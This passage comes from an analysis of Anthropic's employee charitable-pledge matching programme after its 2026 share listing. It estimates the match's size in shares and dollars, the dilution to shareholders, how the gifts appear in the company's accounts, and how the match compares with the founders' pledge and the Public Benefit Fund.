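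AI safety research already depended heavily on one funder, Coefficient Giving, before Anthropic's staff had much to give. In October 2025, Coefficient acknowledged that it held a large share of the field's philanthropic funding and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. Thousands of employees making their own choices could do that, but they will correct much less if they follow Coefficient's advice on where to give.

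## What has the match committed Anthropic to?

TechCrunch estimated in the week of the listing that Anthropic will have to give charities about 560 million of its own shares if staff complete the gifts they have pledged. Those shares are about 3% of the company and were worth $49 billion at the closing price on 23 November 2026. Very little of this cost had appeared in the company's reported expenses by March 2026.

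### A promise counted in shares

Anthropic promised to add a certain number of shares for each share an employee gives, whatever the shares are worth. In February 2026 it arranged a sale of staff shares at a valuation of $350 billion, or roughly $21 a share. At that price, 560 million shares would have been worth about $12 billion. Nine months later, at the listing price of $83, the same number was worth about $46 billion. If Anthropic had promised a sum in dollars instead, its success would have made the promise easier to keep but no larger.

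Anthropic can keep its promise by issuing new shares, which costs no cash but dilutes other holders' stakes. A $1.5 trillion valuation at $83 a share implies about 18 billion shares, including those the company expects to issue for options and similar commitments. Adding 560 million shares would reduce a 1% stake to 0.97%. This dilution is the same at any share price, but the dollar loss rises with the price. At a $1.5 trillion valuation, the holder of that 1% stake would lose about $450 million.

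The 18 billion may already include the shares set aside for the match, in which case the listing price reflected them. Investors who bought at the listing could also have read about the match in the S-1 and offered less. The cost therefore fell mainly on people who already owned stock, including the founders, early backers and employees who pledged nothing.

Anthropic (2026) announced that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares in the offering, worth about $94 billion at $83 each. The match would give charities half that many shares, and Anthropic would receive no money for them.

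### What staff have pledged

TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock and that Anthropic would add roughly $53 billion, both at $95 a share. Canelakes repeats these totals without explaining how TechCrunch reached them. The estimate started from Anthropic's disclosure in its S-1 that it had reserved more than 550 million shares for pledges made before 30 September (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity*).

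Faisal's article is a second-hand summary on a small technology news site, and it says the stock fell 13% on its second day, when it closed down 8.5%. But the arithmetic supports its account of the reserve. At $95 each, 550 million shares are worth a little over $52 billion, close to TechCrunch's figure for the match.

The sums change whenever the stock trades. Each dollar on the share price adds about $560 million to the value of the match.

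| Share price | Employees' pledges | Anthropic's match | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $83.00 (listing price) | $20 billion | $46 billion | $66 billion |
| $87.64 (close on 23 November) | $21 billion | $49 billion | $70 billion |
| $95.00 (used by TechCrunch) | $23 billion | $53 billion | $76 billion |
| $111.50 (first trade) | $27 billion | $62 billion | $89 billion |

The pledges average about $8 million for each of the roughly 2,600 participating staff at the November close. Few participants are likely to be near that average, because early employees received their stock when each dollar of pay bought far more shares.

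The total for the match could still rise or fall. Some of the pledged shares have probably not vested, and if their owners leave, Anthropic may never have to match them. Employees who have pledged since September will add to the total, as will future hires who accept the later terms. Anthropic can limit those additions by offering new staff less, as it did before.

### How much of it falls under the original terms

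TechCrunch's figures imply that Anthropic will add about 2.3 shares for each share pledged. If it matches every pledged share in full, at either 3:1 or 1:1, only one split of the $23 billion produces that average:

- Staff on the original terms pledged $15 billion, which Anthropic matches with $45 billion.
- Staff on the later terms pledged $8 billion, which Anthropic matches with $8 billion.

By this estimate, about 65% of the pledged value falls under the original terms, and matching it accounts for about 85% of what Anthropic must add. Some employees may have pledged more than the limit, and Anthropic would not match the excess. In that case, the share under the original terms would have to be higher to produce the same average. It would be 70% if a tenth of the pledged stock were unmatched.

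This result is plausible. Anthropic's early team was small, but its members got their stock when the company was worth very little. If 500 people pledged on the original terms, their average pledge would be $30 million at TechCrunch's price, a large but believable sum for early employees of a company worth $1.5 trillion.

The calculation may be circular, though. The reserve shows how many shares Anthropic expects to add, but not how many employees have pledged. To calculate the 65%, TechCrunch needed either a separate count of pledges or an assumption about the average ratio. If it assumed the ratio, the 65% only restates that assumption.

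The reserve alone gives a much wider range for employees' pledges. The 550 million matching shares would correspond to 183 million pledged shares if every pledge were on the original terms, or 550 million if every pledge were on the later terms. At the November close, the pledges could be worth between $16 billion and $48 billion. The estimate for the match is firmer because it follows almost directly from the reserve.

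### The cost in Anthropic's accounts

When a company gives new stock to a charity, it records the stock's value as an expense even though it pays no cash. The non-cash expense that Weinberg reported came to more than $660 million for October 2025 through March 2026.

Anthropic's charitable contributions came to $540 million in 2025 and about $125 million in the first quarter of 2026, for a total of about $665 million. The two sets of figures therefore agree if they describe the same gifts. They also imply that Anthropic recorded almost nothing, perhaps $5 million, in the first nine months of 2025, which is odd because it had been advertising the match since at least February 2023.

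The most likely reason is that American companies record a promised gift as an expense only once the promise is unconditional. If Anthropic owes its match only after an employee gives, it would have had little to record while employees were merely pledging. The jump in late 2025 would then mark the first large batch of completed gifts. This fits the timing of the donor-advised funds' sales of Anthropic stock in early 2026. In April 2025, Anthropic was still working out its arrangements with such funds.

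A change in federal tax law may have affected the timing. From January 2026, it slightly reduced the value of charitable deductions for people with high incomes, which gave donors a reason to finish their gifts in December. But the reduction was too small to explain a jump this large by itself.

The $665 million may include gifts outside the match, since "charitable contributions" is a broad label. But nearly all of it was a non-cash expense, and Anthropic had no other known program for giving away stock at the time, so most of it probably comes from the match.

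Anthropic leaves this expense out of its adjusted operating profit, a version of operating profit that excludes certain costs. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026), a collection of press coverage of the filing, quotes The Register's figures for the first half of 2026, which show an operating loss of $693 million and an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion. The first quarter's charitable gifts explain only about 5% of the roughly $2.3 billion difference.

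The match reduces shareholders' ownership of the company, though there is a case for leaving the expense out of adjusted profit because it doesn't show how fast the company is using up its cash. Someone who values Anthropic on adjusted profit should include the promised shares when dividing that value among its owners, or they will miss the cost altogether.

The $665 million is about 1% of TechCrunch's estimate for the match, partly because the stock was much cheaper then. At $21 a share, $665 million would buy about 32 million shares, and at the lower prices of autumn 2025 it might buy about 50 million. But even that is less than a tenth of the number Anthropic has reserved, so the main reason must be that employees had not yet completed most of their gifts.

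Much larger expenses are therefore likely. If Anthropic records the reserved shares at something like the November price, they will cost it more than $45 billion on paper. CNBC reported that Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion. Anthropic may have recorded some of the expense between April and September. CNBC attributes most of the $104 billion net loss for those nine months to changes in the value of convertible notes and derivatives, and doesn't give a separate figure for charitable gifts. The biggest charges will probably come in 2027, since the lock-up prevents many employees from giving most of their shares before then.

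### What outsiders expected in early 2025

In the forum discussion about the reduced offer, one estimate put employees' gifts at $90 million a year before matching. Even with a 3:1 match on all of it, charities would have received only $360 million a year.

If the $540 million that Anthropic recorded for 2025 was all match, employees must have given at least $180 million of stock, since the match was at most 3:1. Nearly all of that would have fallen in one quarter, so employees would have given about twice the forum's annual figure in three months.

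The main change was in the company's value. People in the discussion had in mind a rumoured valuation of $60 billion, and the listing valued Anthropic at 25 times that. Multiplying the estimate by 25 gives about $2.25 billion a year, so the $23 billion that TechCrunch estimates employees have pledged would be about ten years of giving. The comparison is rough because the share price rose by less than the valuation and thousands of people have joined since. Still, it suggests that the forum's view of how much staff would give was reasonable for a company worth $60 billion.

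An annual figure also suggests a steady flow of gifts, but employees have been able to transfer or sell stock only occasionally.

### The founders' pledge and the Public Benefit Fund

News coverage often counts the match together with two other commitments that work differently. The larger is the co-founders' revocable pledge of 80% of their equity, which Pollard values at $112 billion at the listing price. The founders already own these shares, about 1.35 billion of them, so keeping the pledge would not require Anthropic to issue stock or dilute other shareholders.

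The Public Benefit Fund does use the company's stock. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company chose not to make the Fund a 501(c)(3) charity so that it could give in different ways, perhaps including direct payments to groups of people. The Fund will not use its Anthropic stock for lobbying or political giving. The matching program gives employees no say over the Fund's grants. Accountants normally don't count shares held by a company's own subsidiary, so most of the dilution should come only when the Fund sells or gives away its shares.

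The board may also add another 2% of the company to the Fund for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline. Canelakes cites TechCrunch's report that the baseline is the listing price, which would put the first addition at about $124.50 a share. A higher share price also makes the match more valuable, but it doesn't increase the number of shares Anthropic must give for existing pledges.

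| Commitment | Shares | Value at $87.64 | Part of the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Co-founders' pledge | 1.35 billion | $118 billion | 8.0% |
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | $74 billion | 5.0% |
| Match on employees' pledges | about 560 million | $49 billion | 3.3% |
| Employees' pledges | about 240 million | $21 billion | 1.4% |

The percentages use the June 2026 share count, before the listing, and add up to just under 18%. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Approval to Put 5% of Shares in Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reports that Anthropic puts the combined total for the Fund and the founders' and employees' commitments at roughly 20%. The difference may be due to rounding, Anthropic may be counting shares that staff have already given, or TechCrunch's estimate of employees' pledges may be too low.
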